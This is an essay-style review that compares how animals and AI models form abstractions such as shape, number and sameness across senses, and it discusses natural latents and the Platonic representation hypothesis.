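Every dolphin and fish in these experiments had used both senses on other things for most of its life. Molyneux's question is about someone who lacks that experience. Richard Held, Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues tested it in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011) with five people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth until they had surgery. Within two days of gaining useful sight, each felt a shape resembling a toy building block, then tried to pick it out by sight from two shapes.

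They were correct only 58 per cent of the time, close to guessing. Poor eyesight alone does not explain this, because they scored 92 per cent when they matched one seen shape to another and 98 per cent when they did the task entirely by touch. Some improved greatly when the researchers tested them again, sometimes within about a week.

This suggests that the answer to Molyneux's question is no, at least when sight is first gained, but the result has other possible explanations. Matching two views of a block may require only comparing outlines, whereas matching a view to a touch requires some grasp of the block's solid form, which the participants may not yet have been able to see well. Years of blindness could also have weakened inborn connections between the senses.

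Newly hatched chicks avoid this last problem, since they can walk and see almost at once. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and kept them there for a day with either smooth or bumpy objects. When the chicks first saw light, those kept with smooth objects approached a smooth object more than those kept with bumpy objects did. They had no earlier visual experience from which to learn the connection between touch and sight.

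The two results are compatible. Chicks may hatch with a link between sight and touch that people either lack or lose through blindness. The chicks' task may also have been easier. A bumpy surface produces an uneven signal in both senses, so a chick could match the unevenness without representing a shape.

### Which AI models these animals resemble

An adult dolphin resembles an AI model trained on two modalities together. Teng and colleagues describe one such model, a neural network that other researchers trained on recordings of echoes paired with pictures taken at the same moment. The network learned to predict the picture from the echoes alone. It did best with simple layouts, such as a view down an empty corridor, and largely failed with cluttered scenes, such as those with office chairs.

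The network's successes show that echoes carry information about the layout of a room. But training forced the network to connect echoes with pictures, so its successes don't show that a model trained only on echoes would arrive at the same representation as one trained only on pictures. Toby's success with unfamiliar junk has the same limitation. He had never both seen and echolocated those objects, but he had years of practice at seeing and echolocating other things, and could apply what he had learned.

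Matching objects across senses is harder for two separately trained models, because nothing in their training indicates which picture belongs with which echo. If their similarity spaces agree, the distances between objects may be enough to match them. Suppose one system, using touch, places a cube and a sphere 2 units apart, the cube and a rod 5 apart, and the sphere and the rod 6 apart. A second system, using vision, places three unlabelled objects so that A and B are 4 units apart, A and C 10, and B and C 12. The second system's distances are all exactly double the first's if A is the cube, B the sphere and C the rod, and no other assignment fits.

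Comparing distances between objects cannot solve Molyneux's original problem, however well the two similarity spaces agree. The problem has only two objects, a cube and a sphere, and the single distance between them stays the same if you swap their labels. A chick that makes the right choice at first sight must therefore have some further link between touch and vision.

Evolution could have supplied that link by favouring brains in which sight and touch agree from the start, since the chick's ancestors saw and touched the same objects for millions of years. Some brains do bring different senses together in one place. *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation and Visual Sensing* describes such an area in the midbrain of electric fish. Two separately trained models have no shared brain and no ancestors that used both kinds of input, so even the chicks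 are an imperfect precedent for them.

The newly sighted patients may be the closest parallel to separately trained models. Their sight and touch each worked well enough alone, but at first they could not match what they saw to what they felt. They improved rapidly after a short period of using both senses. If the models behave the same way, their representations will not be interchangeable at first, but a small number of paired examples should be enough to translate between them. Researchers can test this by counting how many pairs they need before the translation works on objects outside those pairs.

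## Categories that distant species share

Number depends less on the senses than shape does. Three flashes of light, three clicks and three taps on the arm have almost nothing physical in common, but each is a set of three. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (Ditz and Nieder, 2020) lists mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects among the animals that can discriminate numerosity, the number of items in a set.

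### Estimating number

A system can find the numerosity of any input that it can divide into separate items. It needs a signal that registers each item once, whatever the item's size or loudness, and a way to add those signals up. In vision, large items complicate this because they stimulate more of the eye than small ones. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, describe how a neural network can correct for this by adding up the responses of many small filters that detect local contrast, then adjusting the total for the area the items cover.

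*A generalized sense of number* holds that a truly abstract number sense should work for any set of separate items, whether shown together or one after another, and through any of the senses. Most experiments on animals test only part of this standard.

Without counting, people and animals can only estimate larger numbers, and their errors grow in proportion to the number. This is Weber's law. It means that the ratio between two numbers, rather than the difference, determines how easy they are to tell apart. A common model treats each estimate of a number *n* as a random draw from a bell curve centred on *n*, with a standard deviation of *wn*. The constant *w* is the Weber fraction, and a smaller *w* means sharper estimates. The probability of correctly picking the larger of two numbers *a* and *b* is then

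*P* = Φ(|*a* − *b*| / (*w*√(*a*² + *b*²))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose *w* is 0.2. For 2 against 3, the expression in brackets is 1/(0.2 × √13), or about 1.39, which gives 92 per cent correct. For 8 against 9, the difference is still 1, but the expression falls to about 0.42 and accuracy to 66 per cent. For 8 against 12, which has the same ratio as 2 against 3, accuracy is again 92 per cent. A brain that placed numbers on a logarithmic scale, with the same blur everywhere, would produce much the same pattern, because 2 and 3 are 0.58 doublings apart on that scale, while 8 and 9 are only 0.17 doublings apart.

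The ratio between two quantities affects how well very different animals can tell them apart. Human babies can distinguish sets at a ratio of 1 to 3 within hours of birth, but not at 2 to 3 until about ten months. *Large Number Discrimination by Mosquitofish* (Agrillo, Piffer and Bisazza, 2010) reports that fish that had learned to distinguish 4 figures from 8 did about as well with 100 against 200. In *Continuous versus discrete quantity discrimination in dune snail*, snails seeking shelter from heat chose between two groups of bars. All 24 chose the larger group at 4 against 1, 17 did at 5 against 4, and only 13 did at 6 against 5.

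An animal can show a ratio effect without using number. Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Counting insects* that a honeybee's errors in judging how far it has flown also grow with the distance, which is not a countable quantity. An animal that compared total area could show the same pattern. When the snails could compare only surface area, they reliably chose the larger area just at the easiest ratio, which suggests that the number of bars helped them. But the evidence is thin, since at a ratio of 3 to 4, 17 snails chose the larger number and 16 the larger area.

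### Number neurons in birds

Wentworth's hypothesis is about internal structures, so recordings from neurons are more direct evidence on it than animals' choices are. Ditz and Nieder trained two crows to look at one to four dots, remember the number for a second, and respond when a later display had the same number. The dots appeared either all together or one at a time. Control displays ruled out timing, rhythm, total area and density as clues. The crows scored between 71 and 84 per cent, depending on the bird and the format. In both formats, they mostly confused neighbouring numbers, and they did worse with larger numbers.

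This behaviour alone suggested that the crows had a single sense of number for both kinds of display. The researchers also recorded 376 neurons in a region that may be the crow's equivalent of the primate prefrontal cortex. While the crows watched, 64 neurons responded selectively to the number of successive dots and 45 to the number of simultaneous dots. Only 13 neurons did so for both formats, little more than expected by chance, and the numbers they preferred in each format did not reliably match. During the one-second delay, however, 37 neurons responded to the remembered number regardless of how the dots had appeared.

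Ditz and Nieder then trained a classifier to read the number from delay activity after successive dots. When tested on simultaneous dots, it was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did about as well on new trials with successive dots. Although the crows behaved similarly in the two formats, they therefore used separate mechanisms at first, and a shared code emerged only once they had to remember the number. Macaques show the same two stages, although bird and mammal brains have evolved separately for about 320 million years. In crows, the number code also extends to action. Kirschhock and Nieder (2022), in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity*, found neurons that signal how many pecks the bird is about to make.

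Training may have produced the shared code, because every trial ended with dots shown all at once, and a crow had to relate successive dots to that display to earn food. *Topographic maps representing haptic numerosity reveals distinct sensory representations in supramodal networks* raises this possibility about similar findings in monkeys. The same doubt applies to some of the best evidence that the brain represents number in the same way across senses. In experiments described in *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex*, monkeys learned to match either dots or pulses of sound to a display of dots, and some of their prefrontal neurons responded to number whether the monkeys saw or heard it. Brain scans of people who felt different numbers of touches, but never had to judge or compare them, did not show a code shared with vision, though scans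 could miss a small group of neurons.

Other evidence from people doesn't depend on such training. Newborn babies respond to number across senses, according to research cited by Zhang and Wu (2020) in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. Adults exposed to large quantities for a while underestimate the next set they perceive. Togoli and Arrighi (2021), in *Evidence for an A-Modal Number Sense*, report that this after-effect carries over between sight, hearing and touch.

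Pigeons represent number differently from crows, at least at an earlier stage of vision. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, trained two pigeons to match displays of one to five dots, using new images in every session. Of 467 neurons in a major visual area, 191 were sensitive to number, with 155 firing more as the number rose and 36 firing less. Many crow neurons fire most at a middle number, but none of these 191 was classed as doing so. A logarithmic scale fitted the responses better than a linear one, consistent with Weber's law. Wu and colleagues think these signals could feed into later areas whose neurons respond most to particular numbers.

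The pigeon study could not determine whether the birds' neurons responded to number before training, but it cites two studies of birds that had no reason to attend to number. About 12 per cent of neurons in one crow brain area responded to number while the birds judged colour, and about 11 per cent did in young chicks that only watched displays. In crows trained on number, the figure is 18 to 24 per cent. The studies used different methods, so the difference may not be due to training, but training cannot be the only source of these neurons.

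### Cues that vary with number

Honeybees can apparently keep track of up to about four things. In a field experiment that Skorupski and colleagues describe, bees learned to find a feeder between the third and fourth of a row of large yellow tents. When the researchers moved the tents closer together, about three-quarters of the bees still flew the original distance, past a fourth tent, but a quarter stopped after the third. In a later tunnel experiment, bees still used the number of landmarks when discs replaced the original stripes, or when baffles let them see only one landmark at a time. Other bees learned to match two or three dots to a display with the same number of items, even when the items had new shapes and colours. They could not distinguish four items from six.

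Visual displays with more items also tend to have more total edge, spread over a wider area, and alternate more often between light and dark, a property called spatial frequency. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) trained ten honeybees to choose displays with more shapes and ten to choose displays with fewer. The images came from an earlier study of number in bees and all had the same total black area. The bees reached the required standard after about 41 choices on average and then scored 71 per cent with a new shape, which many studies would have counted as evidence of a sense of number.

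The researchers next tested number against the other cues by showing bees two shapes that had more edge, a wider spread and a higher spatial frequency than three shapes. Only 37 per cent of the bees' choices followed number. MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine neurons that responded only to spatial frequency, and it reproduced behaviour that the earlier study had attributed to number.

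The result shows that these bees relied on other cues, but it doesn't rule out that bees can use number. According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, Howard and colleagues defended related experiments against other critics by saying that they had used thousands of patterns and controlled for spread, density and area. But MaBouDi and colleagues knew of no recent study that had controlled for spatial frequency. The tunnel experiment with baffles is harder to explain this way, because the bees never saw the whole set at once.

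Even if bees use number, they may find it differently from people. People take in up to about four items at a glance, whereas Skorupski and colleagues suggest that bees have to inspect items one after another. The similar limit of about four in people and bees may therefore have different causes. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* accepts that bees may inspect items one at a time but maintains that they still extract number.

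An animal may be able to use number without normally relying on it. The mosquitofish that Agrillo and colleagues tested succeeded when number was the only useful cue, but they preferred to use total surface area when it was available.

### Responses to number without training

Experimenters usually choose the category and reward the animal for using it, so success shows only that the animal can learn the category. Tests without rewards avoid this problem. In *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) showed flashing dots to newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. The chicks distinguished numbers in a ratio of 1 to 3, although the dots' size, edge length, density and spread changed at random. In *Quantity discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish suggests hardwired numerical abilities*, inexperienced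 larvae spent more time near four bars than two. They still did so in separate tests where the two groups had the same density, total area or spread. These studies are some of the best evidence that animals can use number without being taught to, because the most obvious other cues could not explain their choices.

Fruit flies also spend more time near the larger of two sets, whatever the objects' shape, size or total area, according to Bengochea and Hassan (2023) in *Numerosity as a visual property*. The preference depends on the ratio between the two numbers, and flies can learn to prefer the smaller set if it comes with a reward. Silencing LC11, a type of visual neuron three connections from the retina, weakened the preference, but silencing a higher brain area involved in navigation did not. A fly may therefore treat number as a visual property, in which case its sense of number would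 not meet the standard of working regardless of which sense is used. Male mealworms, which are also insects, can distinguish the scent of one female from the scent of three or four, but not from the scent of two.

An animal that spontaneously prefers a larger set may not be responding to number. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* (2026), Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin raised 35 chicks with seven red balls, which the chicks came to treat as companions. A day after hatching, these chicks spent about a minute longer near nine balls than near five during a six-minute test. Another 35 chicks first watched an hour of varied displays that always had an even number of items, and then spent nearly a minute longer near five items than near nine. Loconsole and colleagues suggest that the second group noticed that five items cannot be divided into equal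 groups, which makes them look unbalanced. They did not strictly control area or other continuous cues, so both groups may have responded to those cues rather than to number. Even within one species, sensitivity to quantity may come from more than one mechanism.

### Artificial networks that respond to number

Sensitivity to number also appears in artificial networks that nobody trained to count. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs to name the objects in them. They then showed it 336 images of between 1 and 30 items. Of the 37,632 units in its final feature layer, 9.6 per cent responded to number, each most strongly to a particular number, much as neurons in monkeys do. A small second network, trained to use those units' responses, was 81 per cent accurate at judging whether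 two displays had the same number of items, and its errors followed Weber's law.

Zhang and Wu dispute this result. Nasr and colleagues had counted a unit as number-selective if its response varied significantly with number but not with the style of the display. When Zhang and Wu used 20 images for each combination of number and style instead of 7, the proportion of such units fell to about 2 per cent, and with 80 images it fell to zero. One likely reason is that a larger sample can detect smaller effects of display style, which disqualify a unit even if it still carries information about number. The crow and pigeon studies selected neurons by a similar test, so some of those neurons may also depend on other cues more than they appear to.

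Zhang and Wu also applied the original test to a network with random connections, and took the fact that 12.8 per cent of its units passed as proof that the method was flawed. Other researchers have treated a similar finding as a discovery. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) describes randomly connected networks whose number-selective units can be used to compare numbers even when total area or item size suggests the opposite answer. Zorzi and Testolin's network, which had fixed contrast filters followed by random connections, began with a Weber fraction of about 0.35, which corresponds to about 79 per cent accuracy for 2 against 3 in the model above. Exposure to unlabelled images of sets improved the fraction to 0.20.

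Training improves how well a network separates number from other quantities. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared trained and untrained versions of a widely used image network. The untrained version had slightly more number-selective units (7.7 per cent, against 5.7 per cent in the trained one) and compared numbers almost as accurately (84.5 per cent, against 85.4 per cent). The networks then had to pick which of two displays had the higher proportion of white dots, even though that display had fewer of them. The untrained network scored 49.9 per cent, no better than guessing, and the trained one scored 60.6 per cent. Training made the representations of number and proportion more distinct in all twelve kinds of network the researchers tested. Networks trained without labels, or only on artificial images, also developed this separation.

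In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, number-selective units in an untrained network mostly preferred very small or very large numbers, and their responses varied more than those in a trained network. Layers of simple filters can therefore produce a crude sensitivity to number before the network has learned anything, so two networks may share this sensitivity without having converged through learning. These experiments also have a problem similar to the one with rewarded animals. Researchers trained a separate classifier to extract number from the network, which shows that the information was available but not that the network used it to recognise objects.

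### Same and different

Sameness is a relation between items, so, like number, it can apply to any sense. In *Pigeons Show Same-Different Conceptualization After Training with Complex Visual Stimuli* (1995), Edward Wasserman, Jacob Hugart and Kim Kirkpatrick-Steger rewarded pigeons for pecking one button when 16 icons on a screen were identical and another when all 16 were different. The pigeons were less accurate with icons they had never seen, but still well above chance.

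They may have been judging how varied a display was. In *Entropy Detection by Pigeons*, Michael Young and Wasserman (1997) measured variety as

*H* = −Σ*p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the display that each kind of icon takes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4, but two different icons have an entropy of only 1. In tests with fewer icons, pigeons became much more likely to treat different icons as the same, as they should if they respond to variety. Most people would call two different icons different without hesitation. The pigeons' success with sixteen icons therefore need not rest on the relation that a person would use.

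Pigeons can learn to judge whether two pictures are the same or different, given enough examples. Anthony Wright and Jeffrey Katz (2006), in *Mechanisms of Same/Different Concept Learning in Primates and Avians*, trained rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons with steadily larger sets of pictures. The monkeys did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones once the training set reached 128 pictures, and the pigeons did so at 256. All three species learned the relation, but after so much training, it is unclear whether any of them would have used it without being trained to.

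In *Ducklings Imprint on the Relational Concept of "Same or Different"* (2016), Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik let newly hatched ducklings follow a pair of moving objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. Most later preferred new pairs with the same relation as the first pair, without any training or food reward.

Honeybees have applied a matching rule learned with one sense to another. In *The Concepts of 'Sameness' and 'Difference' in an Insect*, Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) trained bees to choose whichever of two smells matched one they had just smelled. The bees then applied the rule to colours without further training. Unlike the monkeys that matched sounds to dots, they received no reward for linking the two senses.

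### Pigeons and photographs

Pigeons can sort photographs into classes that people have words for. In *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon*, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland (1964) rewarded pigeons for pecking at slides that showed people, using more than 1,200 varied pictures. The people could be near or far, clothed or naked, and were sometimes partly hidden. The pigeons continued to respond correctly to new slides, so they had not just memorised the old ones.

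The animals could still have relied on some simple feature. Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant (1988) found evidence of this in *The Person Concept in Monkeys*. Capuchin monkeys learned to pick out slides of people and did well with new ones, but some of their mistakes were on pictures with patches of red, including one of a slice of watermelon.

Pigeons can learn a category they have no history with. In *Fish as a Natural Category for People and Pigeons*, Herrnstein and Peter de Villiers (1980) trained pigeons to pick out underwater photographs that contained fish, which pigeons have no obvious need to recognise. Other pigeons learned an arbitrary division of the same kind of pictures more slowly. Something about the fish pictures made them easier to group before any reward.

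Astley and Wasserman (1992) tested this more directly in *Categorical Discrimination and Generalization in Pigeons*. They rewarded pecks at some pictures from one class, such as people, but not at other pictures from that class or from other classes. The pigeons pecked more at the unrewarded pictures from the rewarded class than at those from other classes, even though treating the class as a group only caused mistakes. The experimenters had chosen the class but had not taught the pigeons to see its members as alike. The result fits a similarity space in which pictures of people lie near one another. It does not show that pigeons know what a person is, or even that they recognise that the pictures show real things.

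### Which categories have the strongest evidence

Number has the strongest support as a shared category. Untrained chicks and fish larvae respond to it even when experiments control for several other cues, and neurons in birds and monkeys encode it in similar ways. The relation of same and different has the next strongest support. Ducklings respond to it without reward, but pigeons can pass some of the tests by judging how varied the items are. The photograph classes have the weakest support, because people chose them and visual resemblance could explain most of the results.

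Most of this evidence comes from sight. Crows, pigeons, zebrafish and flies have very different brains, but in these experiments they all looked at displays that were easy to divide into separate items. Their agreement shows that different brains can form the same category, but not that the category transfers from one sense to another. The honeybees that applied a rule about smells to colours are better evidence on that question than almost all the animal experiments on number. The clearest evidence that number itself transfers between senses without special training comes from people.

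## Why an abstraction might not depend on the sensor

The honeybees in the matching experiment applied a rule they had learned with smells to colours, although a smell and a colour share no physical property. Theorists have proposed two reasons why an abstraction might stay the same when the sensor changes. First, the same information may be present in many places in the world, so an observer can recover it from any of them. Second, some things may occur together more often than others whichever sensor records them, so learners with different sensors pick up the same pattern of similarities.

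### Two observers of one coin

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. One observer sees only the odd-numbered flips and another sees only the even-numbered ones, so they share no data. Each estimates the coin's bias, its probability *p* of landing heads, from the share of heads in 500 flips. Both estimates will typically be within about 0.02 of the true bias, because the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), is at most about 0.022. If an observer saw only one flip and began by thinking every bias equally likely, her best estimate would be 0.67 after heads and 0.33 after tails, whatever the true bias.

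Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, pick out two properties that a summary such as the bias can have. The first is mediation: once you know the bias, the odd flips tell you nothing more about the even ones. The second is redundancy: either half of the flips is enough to work out the bias. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, and a natural latent is one with both properties. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two sets of observations and Λ is the latent, the conditions are

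*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ) and Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the calculations that recover Λ from each set. Real cases meet the second condition only approximately, since 500 flips never fix the bias exactly.

With just three flips of a biased coin, each treated as a separate part, no natural latent exists. A summary recoverable from each flip alone would have to be the same even when the flips differed, so it could only be a constant, and a constant does not explain why the flips tend to agree. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on how much of the world each part covers. An animal whose sense delivers too little at a time may likewise have no natural latent to find.

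The central theorem is that any latent with the first property determines any summary with the second. Once the value of a mediating latent is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But the two summaries are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Fixing the latent therefore fixes the summary. So if two observers each have a natural latent for the same two sets of observations, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the values.

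The theorem tolerates some error, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with two batches of 1,000 coin flips. They summarize each batch by whether heads or tails came up more often. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

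### What the observers must already agree on

The theorem requires both observers to assign the same probabilities to the same observations and divide them into parts in the same way. The two people watching the coin can meet this condition, because each can have a model of the whole sequence while seeing half of it. The condition is harder to meet for observers with different senses, such as a bat and a bee, which have no obvious common list of observations.

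A stronger assumption about the world avoids this problem. Suppose that two glances at an object and two echoes from it are all independent of one another given a single summary, and that any one of the four is enough to determine that summary. The summary is then a natural latent over the two glances alone, and also over the two echoes alone. An animal that only saw and an animal that only echolocated could each arrive at it without sharing any observations, though neither could tell from its own data that the other had done so.

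Solid objects come close to satisfying this assumption. If you know the shape of a wooden chair, you can work out where the rest of it is from the position of any one part, whether you see that part or touch it. But touch can't reveal colour. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bicycle, in which any small patch can reveal the bicycle's colour. For someone who only sees the bicycle, the natural latent over two glances would contain its colour and position. For someone who only touches it, the latent would contain its position and perhaps how cold the metal is. Both latents contain position, but the theorem doesn't imply that either observer represents it separately from the rest.

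The theory of natural latents has more trouble with number, the category with the best evidence from animals. Seeing three flashes doesn't help an observer predict whether three taps will follow, so there is no information for a latent to carry between them. Their similarity is mathematical. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth conceded that the probabilistic framework does not handle mathematical abstractions at all, giving groups and fields, two structures from algebra, as examples. He expected a later version to cover them.

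Wentworth also said in the interview that the mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agent would converge. *Natural Latents* gives reasons to expect certain systems to use natural latents, but does not prove that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with limited room for information would tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that can be learned from each part alone, so a system that cannot rely on any single input would tend to track it. Both limitations describe most animals fairly well.

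### Learning from what occurs together

Huh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what similarity space an ideal learner would end up with. Their simplified world is a sequence of separate events, and a sensor turns each event into a reading.

The learner receives pairs of readings. Some pairs come from events close together in time, and others are random. Its task is to tell which are which, a method known as contrastive learning. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds that readings *a* and *b* came from nearby events are

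*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) × a constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of *a* and *b*, and the constant depends only on how many of the pairs are nearby ones. The learner scores each pair by the inner product of the two vectors it assigns, and training pushes that score towards the logarithm of the odds. At the end of ideal training,

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + *c*.

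The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. For the equation to hold exactly, the world must also be smooth enough that a single set of vectors can reproduce all the PMI values.

The last step is to add a second sensor and suppose that each is one-to-one, meaning that each event always produces the same reading and no other event produces it. Such a sensor only renames events, which does not change how often they occur together. Two photographs therefore have the same PMI as the two events they show, and so do the two sound recordings of those events. The learners' similarity spaces then match up to a constant, even though the photographs and recordings look nothing alike as data.

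The result can be illustrated with an invented orchard that has four equally common events: the appearance of a ripe berry, an unripe berry, a bird or a caterpillar. Two events of the same kind occur near each other twice as often as they would by chance. Ripe berries occur near birds, and unripe berries near caterpillars, exactly as often as they would by chance. Every other combination occurs half as often as it would by chance. The middle column below gives the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, which are the same for a colour camera and for a nose that can distinguish all four events. The last column is for a camera without colour, which cannot tell a ripe berry from an unripe one.

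| Pair | All four distinguished | Berries look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe berry and bird | 0 | −0.42 |
| Unripe berry and bird | −1 | −0.42 |
| Ripe berry and caterpillar | −1 | −0.42 |
| Unripe berry and caterpillar | 0 | −0.42 |
| Bird and caterpillar | −1 | −1 |

For the camera without colour, berries and birds occur together at three-quarters of the chance rate, which is the average of the rates for the two kinds of berry, and the logarithm of 0.75 is −0.42. The camera's data no longer show that birds go with ripe berries and caterpillars with unripe ones. The similarity of birds and caterpillars hasn't changed, because it depends only on how often those two occur. In this ideal setting, a sensor that merges some events changes only the similarities that involve them.

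### The cap on what two sensors can share

Real sensors are rarely one-to-one. Several scenes can produce the same reading, and one scene can produce several different readings, as when two people describe the same picture differently. Either case breaks the last step of the derivation. Huh and colleagues give two examples: a total solar eclipse, which words may never fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a picture. They propose that the two representations will then align only up to a limit set by the information the two inputs share and each model's capacity.

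The orchard example shows what information can remain under such a cap. Telling four equally common events apart takes 2 bits of information, and the camera without colour provides 1.5. A poor nose that distinguishes ripe from unripe berries but cannot tell a bird from a caterpillar also provides 1.5 bits. Together the camera and the nose identify every event, which takes 2 bits, so they share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, which distinguishes berries from animals.

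The distinction between berries and animals is also an exact natural latent. Either sensor reveals it, and once you know it, knowing one sensor's reading doesn't help you predict the other's. So two sensors that each lose a different detail can still reveal the same coarse category. Much of the animal evidence shows this pattern of agreement on broad groups and disagreement within them. But I chose the orchard's events so that the shared bit would be a sensible category, and the information real sensors share might not correspond to one.

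Huh and colleagues did not derive a formula for how much alignment a given amount of shared information produces, and they left open whether the cap matters in practice. A preliminary test suggested that it has some effect, since a language model's representation of a caption matched a vision model's representation of the picture better when the caption was more detailed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) takes up the question and reports that vision and language models agree less on which items are nearest neighbours as a dataset becomes more crowded, while agreement between models of the same modality is far more stable. A crowded dataset tests finer distinctions, so one would expect this result if the two modalities shared coarse structure but much less fine structure.

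### Attempts at a proof

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) have tried to turn the argument into a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a type of model that people train in practice. A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs treated as views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. Training makes the vectors for the two inputs more similar, while a second term in the objective stops the model from giving every input the same vector.

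Their theorem covers models trained separately on any number of modalities. The models' representations differ only by a rotation if every sensor is one-to-one, the training pairs link the same states of the world in each modality, and the training problem has a single best solution apart from rotations. A rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so the similarity spaces are identical. The proof again relies on renaming, because the models' training problems are all the same when written in terms of the world's states.

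The theory also implies that if two such models use vectors with *k* entries, *k* suitably varied paired experiences are enough to find the exact rotation that translates between them. For vectors with 32 entries, 32 pairs would be enough. This fits the comparison with the newly sighted patients, which suggested that a small number of pairs would be sufficient.

A caption's wording and a photograph's viewpoint each belong to only one modality, so a model that represents them matches models of other modalities less closely. If *ρ* is the fraction of a model's representation that the scene itself explains, and *k* is the number of directions compared, the average squared mismatch with a model of another modality is at least 2*k*(1 − *ρ*). Balestriero and LeCun estimated *ρ* for text models trained on the same captions, using the 32 leading directions of each representation. It was 0.80 for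 a model that learned from different captions of one picture and 0.61 for one that learned to predict the next word. The mismatch is therefore at least about 13 for the first model and 25 for the second, compared with 64 for two models that have nothing in common.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) objects that the theorem is empty in the case that motivates it. If each sensor gives a different reading for every state, and both members of each pair show the same state, training never links one state to another. Any arrangement that keeps the vectors properly spread out is then equally good, regardless of which states it places close together. In a world of 60 states with vectors of 8 entries, the possible solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, and rotations of any one solution account for only 28 of them. Two perfectly trained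 models could disagree as much as possible about which states are close together.

Real captions avoid this problem only because they leave out part of the scene, which violates another premise. Li accepts that the lower limit on mismatch still holds. However, this limit can only show that two models must disagree by some amount, not that they agree.

I think the objection is right about pairs that show the same scene, but a useful general result remains. Pairs can link different states. In Huh and colleagues' derivation, a bird and a ripe berry count as a pair if they appear close together in time. Models can agree if they share these links and the solution is unique, though Li points out that the experiments do not establish uniqueness. Living in the same world is therefore not enough, because learners also need roughly the same experience of which parts of it occur together, and a bat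 hunting at night and a bee foraging by day may not have that.

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that sensors preserve everything. It assumes instead that data have several levels, with the abstract levels in common and the surface levels specific to a language or modality. The researchers created pairs of artificial languages in which a four-level tree of rules generates each sentence. The languages in each pair had the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols below. The researchers then trained a separate network on each language to predict the next symbol.

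When the two networks processed translations of the same sentence, their representations were most similar in the middle layers. The early layers processed surface symbols, and the last layers had to produce them again. Even in the middle, the match was imperfect because prediction still required some surface detail. The match was closer when the languages shared more levels of rules. Networks with too little data learn only the lower rules. They learn the shared, higher rules last, which is one possible explanation for why similarity grows with training.

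The experiment shows that networks can learn a shared abstract level without being explicitly given it. Because Doshi and colleagues built that level into their languages, the experiment can't show that sight and sound have one.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Even if the world has shared structure, a learner could represent it in many ways. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the extreme case of a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, so that it behaves perfectly while its internal states look like noise. Something besides the world's structure has to favour one representation over the others, and Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that might.

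One pressure comes from having many tasks, because fewer representations can support a hundred tasks than can support one. In the orchard, an animal that only had to tell berries from animals could keep or discard information about ripeness, but one that also had to pick ripe berries would have to keep it. This pressure ensures that certain information is present, but it doesn't by itself determine how that information is arranged, since an encrypted version would work just as well.

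The second reason an abstraction might not depend on the sensor is model size. If there is a best representation for a given kind of training, a small model may be unable to express it, and two small models may learn different approximations. A larger model is more likely to be able to express it. This argument assumes there is a single best representation, or at least a small family of them.

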